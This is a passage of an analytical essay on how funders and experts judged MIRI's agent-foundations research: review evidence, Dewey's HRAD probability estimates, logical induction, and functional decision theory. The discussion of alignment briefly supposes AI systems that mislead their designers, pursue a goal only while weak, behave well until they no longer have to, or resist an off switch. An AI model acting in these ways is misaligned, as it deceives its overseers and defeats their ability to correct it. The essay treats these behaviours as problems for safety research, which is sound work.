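Given these numbers, MIRI is right. A lukewarm review has little effect on the donor, a bad one is hardly worse, and only an enthusiastic one has much effect.

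Several lukewarm reviews are stronger evidence than one. Five from independent reviewers of the same work would lower the donor's probability from 30% to about 17%. But the 2016 reviewers read different papers, and some of the advisers had compared notes, so the real effect should be smaller.

A favorable review is also weaker evidence if someone picked it out from several. Suppose ten independent reviewers read the work and the donor hears only that at least one of them called it good. This would happen 89% of the time if there was progress, but also 40% of the time if there was none, so the donor's confidence that there was progress rises to only 49%. If the donor learns that exactly one of the ten called it good, that confidence falls back to 27%. A single favorable review can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how many people the funder asked.

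All of this depends on the column of invented figures, and nobody has measured the real ones. Soares predicted what reviewers would say about work he believed in, but never gave odds for work that had failed. To measure those odds, someone would have to give reviewers old theoretical papers, including some that led nowhere, without telling them how valuable each proved to be. Until then, the claim that reviewers would be lukewarm whether or not the work was valuable is a guess by an interested party. The guess came before the reviews, which counts in MIRI's favour.

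The HOL review is some evidence against MIRI's claim, because the reviewer was impressed just from reading the paper. But people who build proof assistants already agree on what counts as an achievement, and logical uncertainty had no community with shared standards. MIRI's claim may hold only for work that lacks such a community.

Daniel Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, spent about 100 hours on its agenda and discussed it at length, but Open Philanthropy still came away sceptical. In an online discussion later in 2016, Soares said that the size of the gap between him and Dewey had surprised him, and he blamed himself for it. Midway through their discussions, Dewey had written up his understanding, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it. Soares had also let the conversation focus on which specific failure an AI system would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty.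 He thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems by identifying such failures.

A critic in the same discussion preferred a simpler explanation, that MIRI was on the wrong track or wasn't doing very good research. The public record doesn't settle which of them was right. But other funders will struggle to act on even a sound case for a research agenda if a friendly expert can't absorb it in 100 hours.

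### Which papers the reviewers read

Some of the misunderstanding was about what MIRI had submitted. Soares explained in the same discussion that MIRI first sent Beckstead a list of four results, and that one of them was a discovery about how *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* fit together. The obvious method for respecting logical relations prevents a reasoner from learning frequencies, and the obvious method for learning frequencies prevents it from respecting logical relations. Soares thought that the impressive step was to notice this. The theorems themselves were fairly easy, and MIRI finished the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* in less than a week. (The two external reviewers had guessed a day or two and a couple of weeks.)

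Open Philanthropy sent the papers out for review separately, so the reviewers mostly judged the theorems. Only the adviser on *Inductive Coherence* discussed the conflict between the two methods, and called it "perhaps more interesting" than the paper. The adviser was still not very optimistic, but could imagine it leading to something more exciting.

Soares had warned Beckstead that external reviewers would probably not rate either paper as good. As he tells it, Open Philanthropy's staff took this to mean that the external reviews would be uninformative but the advisers' reviews would still be useful. He had meant that the two papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. MIRI was surprised by how much weight the grant decision gave the advisers' reviews, and Open Philanthropy did not expect that reaction.

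MIRI had also offered a paper that the external reviewers did not read. It dealt with the "grain of truth" problem, which arises when several players learn about one another by updating probabilities. Each player has to start by assigning some probability to the truth about the others, which is hard to arrange when the others are as complicated as it is. Soares put the paper's chance of a "good" from the reviewers at 40% or more, higher than for anything they did read. According to Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, it was the only paper on the list that MIRI had written with academic publication and outreach in mind.

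Open Philanthropy left the paper out because, Soares said, it didn't meet the funder's other criteria. One criterion was to avoid work involving Christiano, who had co-written an earlier paper on the same method. The choice was reasonable, but the published reviews probably make MIRI's technical ability look somewhat worse than a different selection would have. The difference can't be very large, because MIRI put out only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, which left few others to choose from.

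Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had a more basic objection to judging the work by its difficulty. In comments written before the reviews, which Soares reprinted, he argued that the techniques that end up in a safe AI system will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." On this view, a difficult proof is a bad sign, since it suggests the researchers are still confused and grasping at complicated results.

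Yudkowsky uses the off switch as his example. People can joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI system's off switch, and he counts it as progress to turn that joke into the problem of how to build a system that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. He wrote that Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for this completely failed, but that anyone who had seen it would know better than to build such a system without first solving the problem it exposed.

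This argument has some merit, and the advisers' form did have separate questions on relevance and difficulty. But the argument makes MIRI's work very hard to criticise. If an easy theorem may be a simple core and a hard one may be a sign of honest confusion, then no report on difficulty can count against the research. Yudkowsky does leave evaluators another test, which is whether the work has stated a problem clearly enough for other people to see that it is open. The reviewers of the two papers on logical uncertainty mostly thought the papers had not done this. They liked the general subject but could not see why MIRI had chosen these particular definitions.

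### The graduate-student comparison

Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to one to three years' output from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student, and this sentence annoyed MIRI's supporters most. Cotton-Barratt called it "bemusingly unfair". He knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and found it plausible that some of the most talented would produce about as much, but he thought the wording implied a much lower bar.

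He also thought that the comparison measured the wrong thing. Much of MIRI's contribution was to put vague problems into technical form, and once someone has done that, the solutions are sometimes easy. He wondered whether the reviewers had looked mainly at the solutions. The remark about supervision seemed confused to him as well, because a student adding to an established field can make progress much faster than someone trying to start one. (He did grant that a supervisor might have improved MIRI's writing.)

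Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who wrote the internal reviews, replied in the comments, at first to someone who thought that Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI by the number of papers it wrote. Steinhardt said this was definitely not the process. Cotton-Barratt took some of the blame because his post had used a phrase about papers written, which he then removed.

Cotton-Barratt said the comparison made him imagine telling a bright student to work on AI safety and coming back a few years later, when he would be "ecstatic to see something like what MIRI have done". He guessed that Open Philanthropy had been measuring how impressive the theorems were, which he accepted as a common academic test of how good researchers are. But he cared more about MIRI's theory-building than its theorem-proving.

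Steinhardt replied that he and at least some of the other reviewers also cared a lot about theory-building. He quoted two external reviews and no internal ones, so as not to reveal who had written what. One reviewer asked why anyone should care about lists in which each sentence implies the next. The other doubted that the delayed-feedback setting was a good model of predicting several kinds of computation at once. Both complaints are about definitions rather than the difficulty of the proofs. Steinhardt added that nobody can judge a definition separately from the theory people manage to build on it.

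Cotton-Barratt conceded that he "hadn't quite done [his] homework" and that the reviews were at least significantly concerned with theory. He had read the same passages as complaints about unclear writing. He still maintained that a good definition can sometimes make the answer to an important question obvious without any sophisticated theory in between. By the end he thought the remaining disagreement was about how much benefit of the doubt to give MIRI. He leaned towards thinking that MIRI was building something useful and explaining it badly, while Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI couldn't express the value of the work clearly, there might not be much of it.

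Steinhardt won the argument about what the reviewers had looked at, but neither he nor anyone else in the thread defended the graduate-student comparison itself. Unlike the individual reviews, the comparison comes without reasons that a reader can check, so it deserves much less weight than the attention it received would suggest.

### Logical induction and the review of 2017

MIRI had a better reply to the reviews than any of these arguments, which was that the two papers on logical uncertainty had already led to logical induction. MIRI wrote that if reviewers hadn't seen the papers as important steps, either MIRI had explained them badly or their importance was hard to assess from the papers alone. But the papers may also have been minor in themselves and happened to lead to something good. Soares came close to saying this when he remarked that neither was compelling alone.

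In logical induction, probabilities are market prices that no fast trader can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. This single requirement is enough to produce the results of both earlier papers. If three sentences, at most one of which can be true, are priced at 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and never has to pay out more than $1. If this mispricing continued along an endless list of such trios, the trader could make unlimited profit, so the three prices have to settle at a total of no more than $1. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with this kind of logical relation between sentences.

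The same requirement makes prices match frequencies, as with the distant digits of pi. The limit on risk solves the problem of delays, which were a major difficulty in *Asymptotic Convergence*, because a trader who can lose only a limited sum can't keep adding bets indefinitely while waiting for the first ones to pay out. EvOp, the algorithm in that paper, got a similar effect by spacing out the predictions it compared.

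In 2016 Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but said it would stay uncertain until it could read a paper. The following year it reported a "very positive review" of the finished work by a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and the machine-learning community in general considered this researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. The review was a main reason for a much larger grant.

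How much weight one favourable review deserves depends partly on how many people the funder asked. The funder said it had earlier failed to find such a person, which suggests that it had been looking, but it didn't give a number. In the worked example, a "good" from a single reviewer raises the donor's probability to 63%, while at least one "good" among ten raises it only to 49%. However, most of the earlier reviewers had never seen logical induction. Their opinions of its two predecessors don't belong in the same pool as the new review, which is probably stronger evidence than the lower figure suggests.

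The balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it thought the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become "much more robust". One very good judge's excitement can support a claim about a small chance of great value, even if most other judges are not excited, but it would be poor support for a claim that the research was probably valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* described Open Philanthropy as having "updated favorably about our technical output", and quoted the whole passage, including the scepticism.

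The critic who had found the 2016 reviews damaging bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. The critic lost. The winner could name a charity, and Shulman chose MIRI.

Others objected to how the funder had reached its decision. In February 2018 a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post complained that a large grant rested on one anonymous expert's opinion of a paper that no journal had published. The commenter wanted an open call for proposals and a panel of experts to choose among them. When the commenter wrote to ask about the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity.

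A panel may well turn down research of this kind when one excellent judge loves it and the others find it baffling. But the secrecy of the 2017 review is a real loss. Anyone can read the 2016 complaint about the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* and see that it had substance. Outsiders know only that the 2017 review changed the funder's mind, not whether the reviewer admired the mathematics, expected it to make AI safer, or both.

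### How often experts agree

If two qualified people often disagree about the same piece of research, either one's opinion is weak evidence. The 2016 reviews contain some striking disagreements, but each paper had at most two external reviewers, too few to estimate how often reviewers disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured the rate of disagreement on a related task, in which AI safety researchers choose the better of two research proposals.

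Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote three proposals for experiments for each of 45 questions, 135 in total. Four researchers independently scored each set of three from 1 to 5. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair they had not talked to.

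Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons made after a discussion by researchers who reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their final test from the easiest cases, 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time.

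The 77% figure is approximate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from different people, which Baig and colleagues think makes it slightly too low. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. AI models can't yet replace the human judges. The best one tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

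These rates make a large difference to the donor who starts at 30%. If a reviewer says whether there was progress and is right 77% of the time, a "yes" raises the donor's confidence to 59%. If the reviewer is right only 53% of the time, a "yes" raises it to 33%. Treating 77% as the reviewers' accuracy is generous, because it is the rate at which they agree with one another, and researchers with similar training can agree and all be wrong.

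Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement, which is relevant to MIRI's claim that reviewers needed more conversation. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. Conversation can clear up these problems. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. More conversation may not change those. MIRI's disagreement with the advisers looks mostly like a difference in expectations, since it was largely about whether future AI systems would run into the problems MIRI was studying.

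*TASTE* is only a rough guide to the reliability of the 2016 reviews. A commenter on the online summary of *TASTE* calculated that the judges spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, whereas the 2016 reviewers wrote several pages about each paper. The 2016 reviewers were also judging finished mathematics, where at least the proofs can be checked, while the *TASTE* judges were assessing plans for experiments that nobody had run.

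The low rates in *TASTE* are more relevant to the advisers' opinions about which research would help make AI safe. Where the advisers agreed strongly, some of them had talked to one another first, and in *TASTE* discussion within a pair did not generally bring researchers closer to agreement with colleagues outside it. All four advisers also already worked with the same funder, which makes them a narrow sample of expert opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would have been.

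## Estimating whether the research will matter for real AI systems

The advisers gave only brief reasons for their low relevance ratings, but Daniel Dewey explained his reasons at length in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He mostly set aside the quality of the mathematics and asked whether it would help anyone build safe AI, and he included numerical estimates in his answer. Objections from colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff who read a draft convinced him that the essay very likely contained mistakes, though he couldn't tell which parts were wrong.

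### The case for HRAD as Dewey understood it

As Dewey understood MIRI's leaders, they thought a catastrophe very likely unless researchers made significant progress on many HRAD problems. He often left conversations with them without a clear idea of why. He therefore fell back on a simple version of the argument, which he and Holden Karnofsky put in their own words:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems there will come a point after which nobody can intervene.
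2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to give the system goals that lead to catastrophe.
4. Designers therefore need such an account, and should start by looking for one.

The argument treats HRAD as basic science, like the work of Maxwell or Turing, which had uses that were hard to predict. It doesn't depend on any particular accident that a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent.

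Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and he shared MIRI's dissatisfaction with existing theories of ideal reasoning. One of these is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an agent that predicts the world by Solomonoff's method and takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. But Dewey doubted whether HRAD would produce something designers could use.

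Soares replied that the summary was decent, but he changed step 3. He wrote that many mistakes that seem small early in the design can make it extremely hard to align a system, meaning to get it to do what its operators intend. He compared them to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a piece of text, and nothing records the text's length. A program that copies text keeps going until it reaches a zero, so if the text is too long for the space available, the program overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers still exploit this. Kamp (2011), in *The Most Expensive One-byte Mistake*, nominated the decision as the costliest in computing. Storing the length in front of the text would have avoided much of the trouble.

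The analogy supports a milder claim than the one Dewey attributed to MIRI. C's designers made later software harder to secure, but they didn't cause an immediate disaster. Soares expected something similar with AI. He thought that a design with a serious flaw would most likely not work, and that another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He worried that they would then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. If so, the theory has to be ready, and usable by engineers, when the developers need it.

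### What the percentages mean

Dewey gave four estimates, each with its own assumptions.

| Estimate | What it is about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD's theories apply to early advanced AI systems | HRAD produces the theories it is looking for |
| About 20% | HRAD significantly helps researchers build aligned AI by the time advanced AI is possible | HRAD is mature, and there has been relatively little other alignment research |
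| About 75% | Other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", is more promising | Nothing about whether HRAD matures |
| About 10% | HRAD significantly helps researchers build aligned AI | HRAD is mature, and there has been a reasonable amount of other alignment research |

The 20% already includes the doubt about whether HRAD applies, so multiplying it by the 25% would count that doubt twice. Then taking a quarter of the result, because other research has a 75% chance of being better, would give 1.25%, an eighth of Dewey's final figure. If HRAD can help only where it applies, the 20% and the 25% together imply that it would help in about four out of five such cases, since 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

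Leaving out the 25% doesn't work either. A quarter of 20% is 5%, and Dewey said 10%. To see how he could be consistent, treat the 75% as the chance that learning from humans works. (This is a simplification, because an approach can be more promising than HRAD and still fail.) Let *a* be the chance that HRAD helps if learning from humans works, and *b* the chance that it helps if learning from humans fails. Then

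0.75*a* + 0.25*b* = 0.10.

If HRAD is useless whenever learning from humans works, *a* is zero and *b* must be 40%, twice the figure Dewey gave for a world with little other research. If *b* is 20%, *a* is about 7%. The second pair fits what he wrote better, because he thought learning from humans might need parts of HRAD, so *a* should be greater than zero. He also wrote that finding serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD than he was, so *b* should be greater than 10%.

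The 10% assumes that HRAD has already matured, so it isn't the chance that a grant to MIRI would do any good. Dewey didn't estimate the chance of HRAD maturing in time. If that were, hypothetically, 20%, the chance that HRAD would mature and then help would be 2%. A donor would still need to estimate how much their money raised that 20%. Dewey called 10% the figure that mattered for decisions, and it made him want to support at least some HRAD work, partly because few others would.

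The percentages are best read as a summary of how Dewey felt about the evidence after a lot of thought. He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%.

### Whether theories of ideal reasoning help engineers

Dewey based the 25% mainly on his failure to find any case in which someone had used a "complete axiomatic" description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design the system so that the problem never arose. He used the term for a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning and that people choose because the axioms, or their consequences, seem desirable in themselves. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory are close to what HRAD researchers are trying to produce, but he found no case of anyone applying them to a real system. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this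 made a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI makes.

He suspected two obstacles. First, theories of ideal reasoning usually ignore how much computation they require, so engineers would have to approximate them, and an approximation may lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He said he had gathered no evidence about this. Second, the theory's concepts may be the wrong ones. Someone might show that a neural network trained to predict its inputs approximates Solomonoff's method, and still know nothing useful about how the network works or when it will fail.

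Soares thought AIXI was a poor test. It mostly combines ideas that AI researchers already had, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible moves, so it adds little for anyone who knows the parts. His examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. In a 2015 essay that he recommended to Dewey, MIRI argued that researchers could have got quite far with neural networks without probability theory, but would have found it harder to make them reliable. For instance, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a system that starts with a prior of zero can never learn that the hypothesis is true. An engineer who knows this can check for zeros before running the system.

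This is a good answer to the claim that axiomatic theories don't help. The axioms of probability are a general account of reasoning under uncertainty, and people who build AI use them constantly. But Soares's examples are famous successes, and neither he nor Dewey counted the attempts at formalisation that produced nothing useful. Even successful theories could take a long time to become useful. MIRI counts 46 years between Shannon's paper on chess and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the human world champion. If advanced AI arrived before a similar delay was over, HRAD would be useless on Dewey's terms.

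MIRI also had a better example than AIXI of what existing theory lacks. In it, a computer the size of Jupiter has to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, programmers would know in principle what to do. The computer could go through all reasonably simple programs that might describe the box, keep those that fit its observations, and choose the actions that they predict will score best. It would never have to examine how those programs work. But diamond consists of carbon atoms bonded in a certain way, so the computer would have to find those atoms in its model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

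The diamond example shows a gap in the theory, but not that people who build AI will need to fill it. They might train a system on examples until it recognises diamond well enough, and Dewey was optimistic about solutions of roughly this kind.

One commenter on the essay thought Dewey was asking too much of HRAD and compared it to temporal logic. When several processes in a program change the same data, they can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state exactly how the processes should behave, for example that any process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. The logic doesn't cover the program's speed or what appears on the screen, but it makes one difficult part much easier to get right. HRAD might do the same for one part of an AI system without describing the whole. Dewey called the comparison interesting. The comparison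 weakens his argument from AIXI, because a theory can be useful without describing any whole system.

Soares's main claim for HRAD was broader still. He expected it to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. A system might settle on extreme solutions its designers never considered, pursue a goal that matches their intentions only while it is weak, or gain something by misleading them. In his view, a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning (what would happen if the system acted differently) would make all of these easier to deal with, although no single HRAD problem corresponds to a single failure. This is plausible but hard to test, because if HRAD didn't help with one failure, Soares could reasonably answer that he had never promised help with that one in particular.

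### Few advocates among AI researchers

Dewey expected that more AI researchers would strongly support HRAD if it were very promising. He took their lack of interest as a sign that HRAD was less likely to be good basic science and less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017. His evidence came from conversations and the 2016 reviews, and he called the technical advisers' assessment "probably the single biggest data point". His percentages therefore partly reflect the advisers' doubts, and counting both the reviews and his percentages in full against HRAD would count those doubts twice.

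He considered whether researchers were put off by MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style, but he doubted that this was the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, the reviewers generally described the papers accurately, as far as he could tell, and some admired Fallenstein and Kumar's work. Reviewers who were merely prejudiced would probably have been more dismissive. Second, AI researchers did take up other topics that MIRI had proposed. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work, and the research centre CHAI published papers on how to specify those values and on systems that accept correction.

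The comparison with MIRI's other topics is clever, since the organisation and its style were the same. But those topics are much closer to what machine-learning researchers already do. A student can use familiar tools to write a paper about learning a person's preferences, but would have to learn mathematical logic to work on self-reference. This could explain some of the difference in popularity.

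A machine-learning researcher in the discussion doubted that the AI community's reaction was informative, because MIRI's work wasn't "on people's radar". This seems right about the field as a whole, since a lack of interest from people who haven't read a paper isn't evidence against it. The advisers had read the papers, so their lack of enthusiasm does count, but there were only four of them. Another commenter noticed that all four had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and listed people outside MIRI who knew its research and could have been asked, such as Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy. The reply was that Paul Christiano probably knew the work better than anyone else outside MIRI, and had started out pursuing MIRI's approach before he changed his mind. His doubts are therefore more informative than a typical machine-learning researcher's, but the group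 was still narrow.

Dewey gave the best counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it had won far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He concluded that the philosophers were missing something, either for social reasons or because MIRI communicated badly. He acknowledged that one could say the same about AI researchers and HRAD, but he thought the cases differed because a very small number of philosophers had seriously studied the decision theory and thought well of it, while HRAD had no equivalent supporters among AI researchers.

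In both fields, Dewey trusted the few people who had looked closely over the many who hadn't. That is sensible, but it means the number of advocates is hardly evidence by itself. His evidence about the philosophers is also thin, because besides those few conversations he relied partly on the absence of good objections to the decision theory, and philosophers who ignore a theory don't write objections to it. Open Philanthropy did find a strong supporter of HRAD later in 2017, the machine-learning researcher who admired logical induction. Dewey had written that he didn't know how many advocates would change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

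Researchers have since used some of the mathematics. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of how several learning agents can predict one another, builds on reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. It lets an agent consider hypotheses about worlds that contain other agents just like it, which solves a general form of the grain of truth problem. This use of earlier work is the kind of interest from other researchers that Dewey had found lacking, though the result is again about idealised agents and doesn't repair a working system.

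### Trust in MIRI's staff

Dewey was reluctant to lower his estimate below 10%, even though the research had no known applications and few advocates, because MIRI's researchers were much more optimistic than he was. He had talked with them over five years and found them thoughtful and dedicated. MIRI had also written about the risk from AI in depth as early as 2001, when very few others took it seriously. He thought it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was.

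This is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it can't support a precise estimate. MIRI saw early that AI could be dangerous, which shows good judgement about what to worry about but is weaker evidence that it can tell which mathematics will help. People also tend to join a research group because they already believe in its agenda, which partly explains their enthusiasm.

Dewey wasn't sure that he and MIRI disagreed much about whether HRAD would apply to early advanced AI. He thought they might instead disagree about whether any other approach would work. If MIRI favoured HRAD mainly because it had given up on the alternatives, its enthusiasm is a reason to lower the 75% but is little evidence about the 25%.

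### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey's preferred alternative came largely from Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason as people do in demonstrations, or in ways that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Developers could also train it to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Christiano argued that the system wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human wishes, because even a vague one is enough to know that the user doesn't want to die.

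Dewey thought that this approach fitted existing AI research well and could cope better with unforeseen problems. He also thought that if HRAD turned out to be necessary, there was a good chance that failures in earlier systems would reveal it. He didn't go above 75% because his arguments were loose, little work existed on the subject, and a system far more capable than people might be much harder to align if it relied on learned rules.

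Wei Dai, who took part in the discussion, objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had been discussed online at least ten times as much. Christiano answered that his own proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their difficulties would eventually come up for MIRI too. For example, a logical inductor can generalise badly in much the same way as a neural network. Dewey added that he found Christiano's reasons much easier to understand than MIRI's, even though Christiano was the only person giving reasons for his approach.

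Dai then asked, more specifically, how an AI could keep up with its rivals if its human overseer forbade a powerful but dangerous technique that their owners allowed. He thought that anyone who took this question seriously would find the case for Christiano's approach less simple. HRAD might avoid the problem by drawing developers towards designs that people understand, but another participant thought this very unlikely to work, and MIRI had not yet given a very good argument that it would. Dai's point about scrutiny is a reason to be less confident in the 75% figure, but not much of a reason to prefer HRAD.

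The comparison also depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If progress is gradual, developers can test systems and correct mistakes as they go. If it is sudden, the first powerful system has to be nearly right, which one commenter thought favoured HRAD. Dewey was not convinced. He worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would add to the risk, and preferred systems that let people correct them.

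### What evidence could settle

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people who argued about HRAD were often defending or attacking different claims. They reduce the case for making HRAD a priority to a logical formula. AI safety has to matter, safety research based on machine learning has to be unlikely to succeed, and at least one of these has to be true:

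- Researchers can become less confused about reasoning, and this helps with alignment even if no exact theory comes of it ("deconfusion").
- An exact theory of rational agents exists, and designers can use it to build an aligned system ("precise specification").
- An exact theory exists that predicts how any AI system will behave, however people built it ("prediction").

Rice and Manheim read Dewey's points about AIXI and the drawbacks of axiomatic methods as objections to precise specification, and they quote Soares's remark about many failure modes as an example of deconfusion. If this reading is right, Dewey and Soares were partly discussing different things. Even if Dewey is correct that nobody will ever build an AI from HRAD's axioms, Soares could still be correct that HRAD would help people think clearly about the AI they do build. Critics of deconfusion separately object that an inexact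 theory has to pass through too many steps, from HRAD to machine learning to advanced AI, to be of much use at the end.

The claims also differ in how easily evidence can refute them. The claim about precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how at least one advanced AI system will act, while the claim about prediction requires a theory that does this for all of them. A single neural network that the theory can't handle would refute the claim about prediction, but not the one about precise specification. Critics of precise specification have to argue that nobody will build the kind of system the theory describes, or that others will build something different first. By 2024 this looked much more likely than it had in 2017, since *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes deep learning as the general method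 for advanced systems and notes that MIRI had lost hope of significant results in time.

Dewey proposed an experiment that could have changed his estimate much sooner, in which researchers would try to use HRAD to understand how a system like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo has to judge Go positions without working out every continuation, so it already deals with a form of logical uncertainty. He thought that attempts to apply such theories to existing systems were the most likely way for him to become more confident in HRAD. A success would have been impressive. MIRI could have explained a single failure by saying that the theory was unfinished, but a long series of failures would have been some evidence against HRAD.

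Evidence about learning from humans is easier to collect, because developers can train such systems and see what they do. But Dewey accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems, which might behave well until they no longer had to. Good behaviour in weaker systems should therefore raise confidence in the approach only up to a point.

The hardest question to settle is whether an exact theory of intelligence exists. People were still arguing about it in the discussion of *What just happened* (Ngo, 2026), a retrospective on alignment research. One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that physics looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. Finding an exact theory would settle the question,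 but repeated failure to find one would not quite prove that none exists. In the same discussion, an early contributor to agent foundations said he saw little connection between the field and the AI systems that companies were building, but loved it anyway as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

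## How philosophers and journals have received the decision theory

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a choice rational, so those who evaluate MIRI's decision theory already know the problems it addresses. In 2017, Dewey thought that philosophers undervalued the theory. Since then, they have published detailed objections to it, and journals have accepted one paper defending it and rejected another.

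### Functional decision theory and Newcomb's problem

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose an alternative to the two theories that dominate the philosophical debate. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that would cause the best outcome. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are the agent's beliefs and goals. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that the same function may be running elsewhere, such as in the mind of someone predicting the agent.

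Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how the theories differ. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full.

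| Theory | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Both |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

EDT treats the choice as evidence about what the box contains. Someone who takes one box can be 99% sure that it contains the million, while someone who takes both has only a 1% chance of the million on top of the certain $1,000. According to CDT, the choice cannot change the probability that the million is there, because the predictor has already left. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

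FDT gives the same figures as EDT for a different reason. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so if the agent's function returned "take both", the model would have returned it too, and the box would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They call this connection "subjunctive dependence".

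FDT and EDT give different answers to the smoking lesion problem, which supposes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. EDT advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend it. The lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the chance of cancer is the same whatever the agent's decision function returns, and an agent who enjoys smoking has no reason to abstain.

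Many philosophers think that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion call for the same kind of reasoning, so anyone who takes one box should also refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, before the prediction, a follower of CDT would sign a contract to take only one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill that box, but she would not sign a contract not to smoke, because signing would not affect whether she has the lesion. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters to the decision.

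### One paper rejected, another published

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems.

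Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but says he did not hold the paper back for that reason, since he is "rarely convinced" by arguments in published papers either. He says a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first of these standards.

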